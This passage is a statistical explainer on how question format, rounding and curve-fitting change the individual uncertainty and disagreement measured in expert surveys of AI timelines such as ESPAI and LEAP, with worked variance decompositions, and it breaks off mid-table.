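# How question format changes the uncertainty measured in expert forecasts of AI timelines

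## What AI timeline surveys ask and which kinds of uncertainty they report

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have collected such forecasts from experts since at least 1972, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. The headline result is usually the year by which the experts, taken together, give the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached. The forecasts also contain two kinds of uncertainty, which are how unsure each expert is and how much the experts differ from one another. Estimates of both depend on how researchers ask the question, how respondents round their answers, and what curve an analyst fits to those answers.

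### A forecast as a curve over years

Ana, an invented respondent, answers a survey in 2026. She gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2070. On a chart of probability against year, her answers are three points on a rising curve. This curve is her cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. It can never fall, since anything that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reason that an ideally consistent forecaster would supply the whole curve. A questionnaire only has room for a few points on it.

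A percentile is the year at which the curve reaches a given probability. Ana's 10th percentile is 2030 and her 90th is 2070. Her 50th percentile, or median, is 2040, so she thinks arrival is equally likely before or after that year. The interquartile range runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th and contains the middle half of her probability. Ana did not state either of these percentiles, but linear interpolation between her three points gives about 2034 and 2059, a range of 25 years.

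Variance is another measure of spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, which is the average arrival year with each year weighted by its probability. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in years. Unlike the interquartile range, both depend heavily on the far end of the curve, and Ana's only answer about that end is that a tenth of her probability lies beyond 2070. If her curve climbs in straight lines from zero in 2026, through her three answers, to 100% in 2100, her standard deviation is about 17 years. If it reaches 100% only in 2200, the standard deviation is 32 years, although her median and interquartile range are the same.

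### The surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report the first edition. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the third and compare it with the second. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. An article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes how AI Impacts gathered the sample for the fourth edition. Zhang and her co-authors surveyed much the same population in 2019, between the first two editions.

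Two newer projects survey a wider group than people who publish machine learning papers. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since 2025. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the EEAI survey of 2025–26, economists and AI experts answered questions about AI's economic effects. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the survey as working paper 35046.

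| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Answer format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two 2015 conferences (21% of those contacted) | Three years or three probabilities | Grace and colleagues, 2017 |
| 2019 survey | September–October 2019, with a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 | 296 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, plus 49 from the 2016 sample | Three years or three probabilities | Zhang and colleagues |
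| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | Three years or three probabilities | AI Impacts |
| ESPAI 2023 | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | Three years or three probabilities | Grace and colleagues, 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | Three years or three probabilities | Portfolio |
| LEAP | About monthly since 2025 | Experts, with superforecasters and the public for comparison | Forecasts of dates and of quantities | Forecasting Research Institute |
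| EEAI survey | 2025–26 | Economists and AI experts | Forecasts of economic effects | NBER working paper 35046 |

The two conferences are NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, both leading venues for machine learning research. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. The main ESPAI question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group of respondents is asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions sound similar, but the forecasts for FAOL are decades later. Zhang and her co-authors asked their new respondents about a less demanding milestone, when machines collectively can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than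 the median person paid to do them.

A survey result seldom rests on the full number of respondents given in the survey's title. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5–50% of participants, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on FAOL. Exclusions also reduce the number. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses in 2019 and kept 296. Nearly all the people they dropped had left the forecasting questions blank, but 12 had given probabilities that did not rise with time, as points on a CDF must. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

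Each ESPAI respondent is randomly assigned one of two question formats and uses it throughout, giving three points per milestone. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate in how many years the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability that it will arrive within each of three horizons. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the 2023 horizons for HLMI as 10, 20 and 40 years. For 2016, the original paper lists 10, 25 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data, give 10, 20 and 40. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the fixed-years format produces later dates. Analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average the curves. AI Impacts takes its headline year from this average, the "aggregate forecast".

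LEAP's questions are more varied. In a wave that opened in April 2026, the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and 2037 for the public. Another question in the same wave asked how long a task, in hours, models would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. Percentiles and variance apply to these answers too, since a CDF can be defined over hours or growth rates as well as years.

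### Three kinds of spread

Ana's range from 2030 to 2070 is individual uncertainty, the spread of one respondent's own distribution. Suppose Ben and Chloe answer the same question and give medians of 2034 and 2090. Disagreement is the difference between their medians and Ana's. Sampling error is how far the respondents' average is likely to be from the average of the whole population they came from.

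The main chart in the 2017 ESPAI paper shows all three kinds of uncertainty, which may be why readers confuse them. Each grey line is the CDF of one respondent from a random subset. The more steeply a line rises, the more confident that respondent is about the date. The horizontal spread of the grey lines shows disagreement between respondents. The chart also shows the mean of all the individual curves, with a 95% confidence band that represents only sampling error.

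Grace and colleagues computed that band by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from the respondents, each the same size as the original group. They sampled with replacement, so some people could appear more than once in a sample and others not at all, and they kept each person's answers together. They then recalculated the mean curve for each sample. For each future year, the band covers the middle 95% of the recalculated means.

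The 95% band around the mean curve is narrow, but a band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. For example, suppose half the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 20% and the other half put it at 80%. The mean is 50%. With 1,714 respondents, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the 95% band around this mean would run from about 48.6% to 51.4%, though no respondent gave an answer inside that band. With only 100 respondents, split the same way, the band would widen to about 44% to 56%.

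Sampling error shrinks as a survey grows, and quadrupling the number of respondents halves the width of the band. Disagreement between respondents and each respondent's own uncertainty do not shrink in this way. In the caption to their chart, Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 band is thinner than the 2022 band because the sample had grown, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

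For each milestone, the same papers also report the interval between the years at which the mean curve passes 25% and 75%, and they caution that this interval does not represent estimation error. It reflects what respondents believe, but it combines each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Suppose a hundred people all give Ana's curve. Suppose another hundred are each certain of one particular year: ten name years up to 2030, forty name years between 2030 and 2040, forty name years between 2040 and 2070, and ten name later years. If the years are spread evenly within those groups, the two mean curves are nearly the same, with the same median and interquartile range. But the spread comes entirely from individual uncertainty in the first hundred and entirely from disagreement in the second. An analyst needs the individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

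In the real data, respondents disagree substantially. In 2016, the mean curve reached 50% after 30 years for respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and after 74 years for those who had done so in North America. Researchers seem only partly aware of this disagreement. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% chose "not much", 46% a moderate amount and 10% "a lot".

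The confidence band is still the right tool for testing whether average opinion has moved. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents three years later, the group's 50% year had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people they could not distinguish the shift from chance. The 50% year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, and a test on the respondents who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format found a significant difference. Portfolio lists the headline HLMI years for the four editions as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. The second later became 2060 after AI Impacts made small changes to its code and data cleaning, and a bootstrap cannot capture that kind of change.

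The bootstrap also cannot detect bias in who replies, because it only resamples the people who did. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts looked up the demographics of many 2023 non-respondents and found that people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee. As a group they expect HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably have produced a somewhat earlier date. In the 2024 edition, Portfolio reports, the authors suspect that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, and the narrow band around 2042 does not account for their age or for bias in who replied.

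For someone planning around a date, mistaking one spread for another can be costly. Consider an official who must decide when a retraining program for displaced workers has to be ready. If she takes the confidence band on the 2023 chart for the range of plausible dates, she will plan for the late 2040s and treat the 2030s as safe. The mean curve itself gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and leaves half the probability for the years after 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the ESPAI data, advises against quoting the 50% year alone and offers two points instead: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible. (The years are later than the HLMI figures because this summary covers both questions.)

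The source of those 55 years also matters to her. If they come mostly from disagreement among the experts, she can ask why they differ and whether some have better reasons or a better record, and the answers might narrow her range a lot. If each expert's own uncertainty is that wide, choosing among them will help her little, and she needs a program that can start early or wait.

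## Defining the measure: individual uncertainty and disagreement

The official's question about those 55 years has an exact answer if she measures spread as variance. Suppose she picks a respondent at random, with equal probability, and then draws an arrival year from that respondent's distribution. By the law of total variance, the variance of that year is the average of the respondents' own variances, which is their individual uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which is their disagreement. The within share is individual uncertainty as a fraction of the total variance.

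### The law of total variance

Let T be the year she draws, mᵢ and vᵢ the mean and variance of respondent i, and M the average of all the means. The distance from T to M can go by way of the respondent's own mean:

T − M = (T − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − M)

Squaring both sides gives

(T − M)² = (T − mᵢ)² + 2(T − mᵢ)(mᵢ − M) + (mᵢ − M)²

Now average over respondent i's distribution. The term (T − mᵢ)² becomes vᵢ, by the definition of variance. The product in the middle becomes zero, because T − mᵢ averages to zero and mᵢ − M is a constant for that respondent. The term (mᵢ − M)² stays as it is. Averaging over respondents as well leaves

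total variance = average of vᵢ + average of (mᵢ − M)²

The distributions can have any shape, so long as their means and variances exist.

In an example with two experts, expert A expects the milestone in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 5, and expert B expects it in 40 years, with a standard deviation of 20. Individual uncertainty is the average of their variances, 25 and 400, which is 212.5. Disagreement is the variance of their means, which is 225 because each mean is 15 years from the overall mean of 25. The total variance is 437.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 years. Individual uncertainty makes up 49% of the total variance and disagreement 51%.

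It is easy to get this sum wrong. Averaging the two standard deviations gives 12.5, and squaring that gives 156 instead of the correct 212.5. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) finds the same error in a benchmark that the Federal Reserve publishes with its interest-rate committee's minutes. The benchmark averages each forecaster's typical error instead of the squared errors, so it understates uncertainty whenever some forecasters err more than others. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statistics packages do by default, doubles the disagreement between two experts to 450, but with 300 respondents it adds only a third of one percent.

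Medians cause more trouble because surveys usually publish them, while the law of total variance requires means. If A and B hold lognormal beliefs (in which arrival within half the median waiting time is as likely as arrival after at least twice that time), their medians are 8.9 and 35.8 years. The variance of these medians is 180, so adding it to the average individual variance gives 45 less than the total variance. The mean, like the standard deviation, also depends on the far end of the curve. Ana's median is 2040, but her mean is 2047 if her curve ends in 2100 and 2052 if it ends in 2200.

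### Years or log years

An analyst can also measure the waiting time on a logarithmic scale, using the same lognormal beliefs. The variance of the log is then ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²). Both experts have a standard deviation of half their mean, so this variance is ln 1.25, or 0.223, for each. Their average logs differ by ln 4, or 1.386, which gives a variance between them of 0.480. The split becomes 32% individual uncertainty and 68% disagreement, even though the experts' beliefs are unchanged.

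The shift comes from B. In years, B supplies 400 of the 425 units that go into the average variance, so the individual part mostly reflects B's uncertainty. In logs, A and B are unsure by the same factor, and the fourfold gap between their dates stands out.

The better unit depends on the use. If each year of delay costs the official's program the same amount, plain years suit her problem. Log years suit someone who thinks in proportions and considers 20 years instead of 10 as large a mistake as 80 instead of 40. Logs also remove the mismatch over medians, because the average log of a lognormal distribution is the log of its median.

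But logs magnify small differences close to the present, and zero has no logarithm. In 2019, some of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues answered zero years for a laundry-folding robot. The within share also depends on the starting date. If A and B had the same arrival years in mind but the analyst counted from ten years earlier, lognormals with matching means and standard deviations would give a within share of 35%. Anyone comparing the shares published for LEAP and the EEAI survey should therefore check the unit before interpreting the difference.

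### Remote dates and "never"

Answers to a question about arrival dates have no upper limit. In 2019, Zhang and her co-authors asked 20 people how many years it would take until there was a 90% chance that machines were routinely proving publishable theorems. The median answer was 45 years, but the mean was 3,067 because one person wrote 60,000, possibly just to express doubt that it would happen. Without that answer, the mean would have been about 70. The standard deviation is about 13,000 years, nearly all of it due to the same answer.

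Such a reply can inflate the total variance and also change how it divides between individual uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose an expert C joins A and B, and puts a 90% chance on arrival in 20 years and a 10% chance on arrival in 10,000. The within share rises from 49% to 93%, because C's own variance is now almost all of the total. If C were instead certain of 10,000 years, nearly all the variance would be disagreement. In logs, adding C still has a large effect, raising the within share from 32% to 75%.

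Giving some probability to "never" causes a worse problem. If C gives it even 1%, C's mean waiting time is infinite and the variance is undefined, and taking logs does not help. Analysts mostly avoid this by fitting a curve that must reach 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gamma curves do this even though some respondents may believe the milestone will never arrive. Analysts can instead compute the variance assuming the milestone arrives, and report the probability of "never" separately. The variance then shows no disagreement between two experts who agree on when the milestone would arrive but disagree on whether it will.

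### Other measures of spread

The table applies several measures to A and B, assuming lognormal beliefs throughout.

| Measure | Within share for A and B | With some probability of "never" | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in years | 49% | Undefined | Remote dates dominate |
| Variance in log years | 32% | Undefined | Depends on the starting date; excludes zero |
| Interquartile range | No exact split | Works if "never" has less than 25% | The outer half of each distribution |
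| Entropy, one-year bins | 87% | Works | How far apart the dates are |
| Arrival within 20 years | 28% | Works | Every other year |
| Arrival within 40 years | 75% | Works | Every other year |

The interquartile range is the usual measure of spread when long tails are a concern. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) applies it to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, in which respondents assign probabilities to a set of bins, with an open-ended bin at each end. The variance depends on where the analyst closes those end bins, but the interquartile range is affected only if a forecaster puts more than 25% in one of them, which happened in fewer than 1% of responses.

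Some AI researchers' answers do not extend far enough to locate the quartiles of their forecasts. Among 22 people who gave probabilities for HLMI in 2019 in the repeat panel run by Zhang and colleagues, the median chance of arrival within 40 years, the longest horizon in the question, was 10%. So for at least half of them, even the 25th percentile fell beyond that horizon.

Interquartile ranges do not add up either. Expert A's range is 5.8 years wide and Expert B's is 23.2. Their medians are 26.8 years apart, and the pooled distribution's interquartile range is 26.9 years. If both experts were completely certain of their medians, the pooled range would be almost exactly the same, so here it contains practically no information about individual uncertainty.

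Entropy does add up. An analyst sorts the years into bins, with "never" as one more bin, and computes roughly how many yes-or-no questions it would take to find the bin in which the milestone falls. The entropy of the pooled distribution equals the average entropy of the individual ones plus a disagreement term, which is zero when everyone holds the same distribution. But entropy ignores distance. If one person is certain of 2035 and another is certain of 2045, they disagree by one bit, and they would still disagree by one bit if the second person were certain of 2535. Entropy also depends on the width of the bins, because narrower bins add to each person's entropy without adding to the disagreement. For A and B, changing from one-year to one-month bins raises the within share from 87% to 92%.

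An analyst can also ask whether the milestone will have arrived by a set year, instead of asking for a date. A respondent who gives this a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The law of total variance still applies, with the variance of the p's as the disagreement, and the calculation doesn't depend on the tails of the respondents' distributions. But the result depends on the year chosen. At 20 years, A's probability is 96% and B's is 11%, so the total variance is mostly disagreement, while at 40 years A is nearly certain and B is at 59%, so it is mostly B's own uncertainty.

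All the exact splits of variance measure disagreement by comparing central values or single probabilities. Under the law of total variance, two experts with the same mean do not disagree, even if one is confident and the other vague. Rich and Tracy therefore also measure the average horizontal gap between two people's CDFs, known as the Wasserstein distance. For A and B it is 30 years, the same as the gap between their means, because B's curve lies to the right of A's throughout. In the European data, the gap between point forecasts explained 62–80% of the variation in this distance when forecasters were far apart, but only 4–20% when they were close together. If AI experts' dates converge, a measure based only on their means will miss most of their remaining disagreement.

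### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Many surveys collect only one number from each person, so each person's probability distribution remains unknown. By the early 1980s, economists were using the variance of point forecasts across respondents instead and labelling it "inflation uncertainty". This practice assumes that people disagree more when each is less sure.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) objected that disagreement and individual uncertainty can occur in any combination. Forecasters can agree on a number while all being unsure of it, or each be confident of a different one. They also read the same statistics, use similar models and dislike standing out, which draws their point forecasts together without making anyone better informed.

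Zarnowitz and Lambros could test the assumption because one American survey had collected both kinds of answer since 1968. Respondents gave a point forecast for inflation and for growth in nominal output, and also spread 100 chances over one-point intervals. Zarnowitz and Lambros matched 3,378 of these distributions with the same person's point forecast, using only people who had taken part at least 12 times. For inflation, the average standard deviation of the individual distributions was larger than the standard deviation of the point forecasts in nearly every year. For output growth, it was clearly larger at horizons of a few months, but the two differed little at longer horizons. Individual uncertainty also changed much less from year to year than disagreement did. They discarded 116 replies that put all 100 chances in a single interval, although some of those forecasters may really have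 been that sure. This slightly favored the finding that individual uncertainty was larger than disagreement.

Later economists asked whether individual uncertainty and disagreement at least rise and fall together. In 2003, Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind extended the American series and found the two related closely enough that disagreement could serve as a proxy for individual uncertainty. But they had fitted a normal curve to each person's histogram, and Rich and Tracy recount that critics questioned this method for forecasters who had used only one or two intervals.

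*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) treats a forecast error as partly a shock that nobody foresaw and partly the forecaster's own mistake. The average squared error across forecasters then equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement, by the same algebra as the law of total variance. If the milestone arrives in 30 years, A's central forecast is off by 20 and B's by 10, so the average squared error is 250. Their average forecast, 25, is off by 5, which gives a squared error of 25, and their disagreement is 225. Before the outcome is known, the squared error of the average forecast is also unknown, so the variance of future common shocks replaces it, and uncertainty equals disagreement plus that variance. Disagreement is therefore a good proxy for uncertainty only when the common shocks are small or steady, which depends on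 how stable the times are and how far ahead people are forecasting.

Lahiri and Sheng use "uncertainty" to mean how wrong a randomly chosen forecaster is likely to be, which includes disagreement. In the law of total variance, individual uncertainty is how wrong respondents think they might be, and disagreement is added to it. Combining these two definitions gives a test that can be applied before the outcome is known. Whatever year the milestone arrives, the average squared error of A and B cannot be less than their disagreement of 225. Their own distributions imply an average of 212.5, so as a pair they are certain to do worse than they expect. The same is true of any group with a within share below 50%, provided its members are forecasting the same event and their answers record what they believe.

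Rich and Tracy tested whether individual forecasters whose predictions differed more from the others' were also less certain. They used the European survey from 1999 to 2017, in which about 40 forecasters a quarter predicted growth, inflation and unemployment a year ahead. The distance between point forecasts explained almost none of the variation in uncertainty. The Wasserstein measure had a statistically significant effect and explained somewhat more, but still little. Results for the years before 2008 and after 2009 were much the same.

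Their data suggest that this is because each forecaster's uncertainty seems to be a personal habit, fairly constant from one quarter to the next. Disagreement depends more on events, and it rose sharply for all forecasters during the financial crisis. A team led by Gianna Boero did find a strong correlation between disagreement and uncertainty in the Bank of England's survey when the sample included the crisis, but most of it came from the crisis's opening months. A very large jump in disagreement therefore probably does accompany a rise in uncertainty, but ordinary changes in disagreement are a poor guide to uncertainty.

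It is hard to judge how far this carries over to AI timelines. Zarnowitz and Lambros studied horizons of little more than a year, and *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, goes no further than five years. Shocks that would surprise every AI researcher at once, such as a war or an unexpected discovery, should matter far more over several decades, so by Lahiri and Sheng's reasoning disagreement would leave out more of the uncertainty. However, AI researchers also disagree far more than inflation forecasters do. ESPAI has had four editions, too few to show whether individual uncertainty and disagreement move together. To measure how unsure respondents are, a survey has to ask each of them for more than one point on their probability distribution.

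### Unstable answers

Measured disagreement is the variance of the answers people recorded. A respondent who types 10 instead of 100, or who picks a year in a few seconds and would pick another tomorrow, adds to it even if their opinion is the same as everyone else's. If each recorded mean is a settled opinion plus an unrelated error, measured disagreement is the variance of the opinions plus the variance of the errors. We cannot separate the two with a single round of answers.

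Asking the same people the same question again can separate real disagreement from slips, the random errors people make when they report their forecasts. Subtracting one of a person's answers from the other cancels their settled opinion and leaves only the slips, so half the average squared difference estimates the variance of the slips. Suppose that in a large group, individual uncertainty has an average variance of 212.5 and disagreement has a variance of 225. If a repeat a week later puts the variance of the slips at 90, only 135 of the disagreement is real, and individual uncertainty's share of the total variance rises from 49% to 61%. Slips also make some individual distributions too narrow and others too wide.

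The repeat panel of 2016 and 2019 is the closest timeline research has come to such a check. Zhang and colleagues received 84 replies and could match the HLMI forecasts of 49 people, all of whom had answered in the same format both times.

| Answer | 2016 mean | 2016 median | 2019 mean | 2019 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely (27 people) | 75 | 17 | 42 | 20 |
| Years until 50% likely | 453 | 47 | 125 | 40 |
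| Years until 90% likely | 11,315 | 97 | 625 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 9% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 21% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 42% | 22% | 25% | 10% |

The medians of the 27 people who gave years hardly moved, while the mean of their 90% answers fell by a factor of 18. The 2016 answers for 90% add up to about 305,000 years, and half of them were 97 years or less, so at least one person must have written more than 23,000. The 2019 answers add up to about 17,000 years, so nobody can have written more than that. At least one researcher therefore brought the 90% date forward by more than 6,000 years within three years. In a variance measured in years, that one revision would outweigh the answers of the other 26 people combined.

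Among the 22 people who gave probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% in 2016 to 25% in 2019. If their opinions hadn't changed, the average should have risen slightly, because the 2019 survey's 40-year period ended three years later. A test on each person's paired answers gave a p-value of 0.03 for this group and 0.86 for the people who gave years.

The test that gave 0.86 detects only movement in a common direction, so it can't show that individual opinions were steady. If half the group had moved 20 years earlier and half 20 years later, it would have detected no shift, even though everyone's answer had changed. The correlation between people's first and second answers is more useful because, when the question is repeated soon afterwards, it estimates how much of the measured disagreement is settled opinion.

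Three years is also too long a gap for measuring noise in the forecasts. AI changed between 2016 and 2019, and researchers may have revised their forecasts in response. Half the squared difference between the two rounds would count those revisions as noise, so it could give only an upper limit on the noise. The panel may be unrepresentative as well, since 14% of those who replied had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

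Economists' individual uncertainty and disagreement are fairly stable across repeated surveys. Rich and Tracy sorted the European forecasters into four equal groups by how uncertain they were. In three of the groups, more than half the members were still in the same group three months later, compared with the 25% expected by chance. How much each forecaster disagreed with the others also persisted, though less strongly. No timeline survey has a comparable record, but a monthly panel such as LEAP could start one by asking some members the same question again after a few weeks.

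## Asking for dates or asking for probabilities

In ESPAI, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two question formats. Some are given fixed probabilities and asked for dates, while others are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold nearly the same opinions, so any large difference between their answers comes from the format.

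### The randomized comparison

AI Impacts splits respondents evenly between the formats. Most timing questions in the fixed-years format ask about 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question asks about 40 years instead of 50 because of a typo in the 2016 questionnaire. AI Impacts kept the typo so that later editions would stay comparable.

The table gives the 2023 answers as AI Impacts reports them before any curve fitting. The brackets hold the middle 70% of answers.

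| Milestone | People who gave dates | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% likely in 5 years (2–20) | Within 10 years: 10% (0–50%) |
| HLMI | 50% likely in 20 years (7–50) | Within 20 years: 30% (4–75%) |
| HLMI | 90% likely in 50 years (15–100) | Within 40 years: 50% (10–95%) |
| FAOL | 10% likely in 40 years (10–100) | Within 10 years: 0% (0–10%) |
| FAOL | 50% likely in 70 years (20–200) | Within 20 years: 2% (0–30%) |
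| FAOL | 90% likely in 100 years (35–500) | Within 50 years: 10% (0–60%) |

People asked for dates gave earlier median forecasts than people asked for probabilities. Half of those who gave dates put the 50% point for HLMI at 20 years or sooner, so they thought HLMI was at least 50% likely within 20 years. If the people asked for probabilities had held the same opinions, their median for 20 years would have been 50%. It was 30%, and it did not reach 50% until the 40-year question. For FAOL, interpolating linearly between the median dates gives about a 23% chance within 50 years, while the people who gave probabilities had a median of 10%.

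The gap also appears for a single occupation. In 2023, about 85% of the people who gave dates thought there was at least a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Only about half of those who gave probabilities put the chance that high. Their median probability for 2073 was 90%, although more than 85% of the people who gave dates thought the chance would reach 90% well before then.

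Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged the curves within each format. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. A survey using only one format would therefore have produced a forecast of either 2040 or 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, so changing the format between editions of a survey could produce or hide a shift of that size.

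Regressions on the earlier surveys also show shorter timelines with the fixed-probabilities format, but they estimate the size of the effect less precisely. In 2019, the format made timelines 43% shorter, not 57% shorter as Zhang and colleagues write. Their coefficient on the logarithm of years is −0.570, and e to the power −0.570 is 0.57, so timelines were 57% as long. The standard error of 0.195 gives a 95% interval from about 17% to 61% shorter. The first ESPAI paper, by Grace and colleagues, reports a corresponding coefficient of −0.34 for 2016, or about 29% shorter, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

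Zhang and her co-authors ask anyone who cites their regression to mention that none of its significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. That correction is arguably too strict for question format, because they assigned the format at random and the 2016 survey had already linked it to shorter timelines. A bigger concern is that the regression relies on extrapolated dates. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 50 years has not said when it becomes 50% likely, so that date comes from the fitted curve. The comparison of raw medians avoids this problem.

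### What changes besides the date

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives medians in both formats for HLMI and several occupations. The table below shows how the gap between the formats varies with the probability. Each cell gives the number of years until the median reaches a given probability, first for people who gave dates and then for people who gave probabilities. "About" marks a straight-line interpolation between two answers.

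| Milestone and survey | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | 5; before 10 | 10; 10 | 20; about 43 |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 | 5; before 10 | 13.5; about 17 | 20; about 49 |
| Surgeon, 2016 | 10; about 13 | 30; 50 | 50; after 50 |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 25; 50 | 50; after 50 | 100; after 50 |
| HLMI, 2016 | 15; 20 | 40; after 40 | 100; after 40 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5; 10 | 20; 40 | 50; after 40 |

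AI Impacts describes the fixed-years answers as universally later, which is slightly too strong. Both groups give truck driving an even chance of being automatable in 10 years. They differ only at higher probabilities, where the fixed-years group reaches 90% after about 43 years and the other group after 20. For truck driving, the fixed-years format therefore widened the gap between the 50% and 90% points from 10 years to about 33.

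In the 2023 HLMI answers, the gap between the 10% point and the 50% point is 15 years for people who gave dates and 30 years for people who gave probabilities for fixed years. An analyst who measures width in years would conclude that the fixed-years format makes people much less certain. On a logarithmic scale the widths are equal, because the 50% point is four times as far away as the 10% point in both groups, so an analyst using that scale would conclude that the format only makes the forecasts later. These figures are medians of separate answers, so they only approximate the width of a typical person's distribution.

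Disagreement is harder to compare because the two formats handle extreme opinions differently. Away from the extremes, people who gave probabilities seem to disagree over a longer stretch of years. Among people who gave dates, 85% thought HLMI was at least 10% likely within 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the share reached 85% only at 40 years. But nothing limits the dates a respondent can write. The median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years away, while the mean was about 457,000 years away. Grace and colleagues replace answers such as "never" with 100 million years. Four such answers among some 870 people would be enough to produce that mean, so a few replies again dominate the variance.

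A doubter in the fixed-years format writes 0%, which can't inflate any estimate but leaves a gap in the data. At least 15% of the people who gave probabilities for FAOL put 0% on the next 50 years, and therefore on all three horizons. Someone who gives these answers might be sure that FAOL will arrive in 2100, or might have no idea which of the next ten centuries it will arrive in. Their measured uncertainty depends entirely on the curve the analyst chooses.

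### Format as a third component of variance

An analyst who combines the two groups without accounting for format counts the gap between them as disagreement. Suppose the groups are equal in size and their mean dates differ by 20 years only because of the format. Each group's mean is 10 years from the overall mean, so combining them adds 10², or 100 squared years, to the variance of the means. For experts A and B, whose individual uncertainty was 212.5 squared years, apparent disagreement rises from 225 to 325. Individual uncertainty's share of the total variance falls from 49% to 40%, although the experts' actual uncertainty and disagreement haven't changed.

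The law of total variance can separate out this effect if the analyst applies it a second time, to the respondents' means. Let M_f be the average of the means among people who received format f. The distance from respondent i's mean to the overall mean is then

mᵢ − M = (mᵢ − M_f) + (M_f − M)

Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, as before, and leaves

total variance = individual uncertainty + disagreement within formats + variance of the format means

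If two groups of respondents have means d years apart and one group contains a fraction p of the respondents, the variance between the groups is p(1 − p)d². This equals d²/4 when the groups are the same size. With a gap of 20 years and a 30–70 split, it is 84 years squared.

The 2023 medians suggest that the fixed-years format roughly doubles the forecast time until HLMI instead of adding a constant number of years. Suppose that A and B gave dates, and that two more experts with the same beliefs gave probabilities that imply means and standard deviations twice as large. A and B have means of 10 and 40 years, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 years. The other two experts have means of 20 and 80 years, with standard deviations of 10 and 40 years.

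| Component | Squared years | Share | Log years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty | 531.25 | 42.5% | 0.223 | 27% |
| Disagreement within formats | 562.5 | 45% | 0.480 | 58% |
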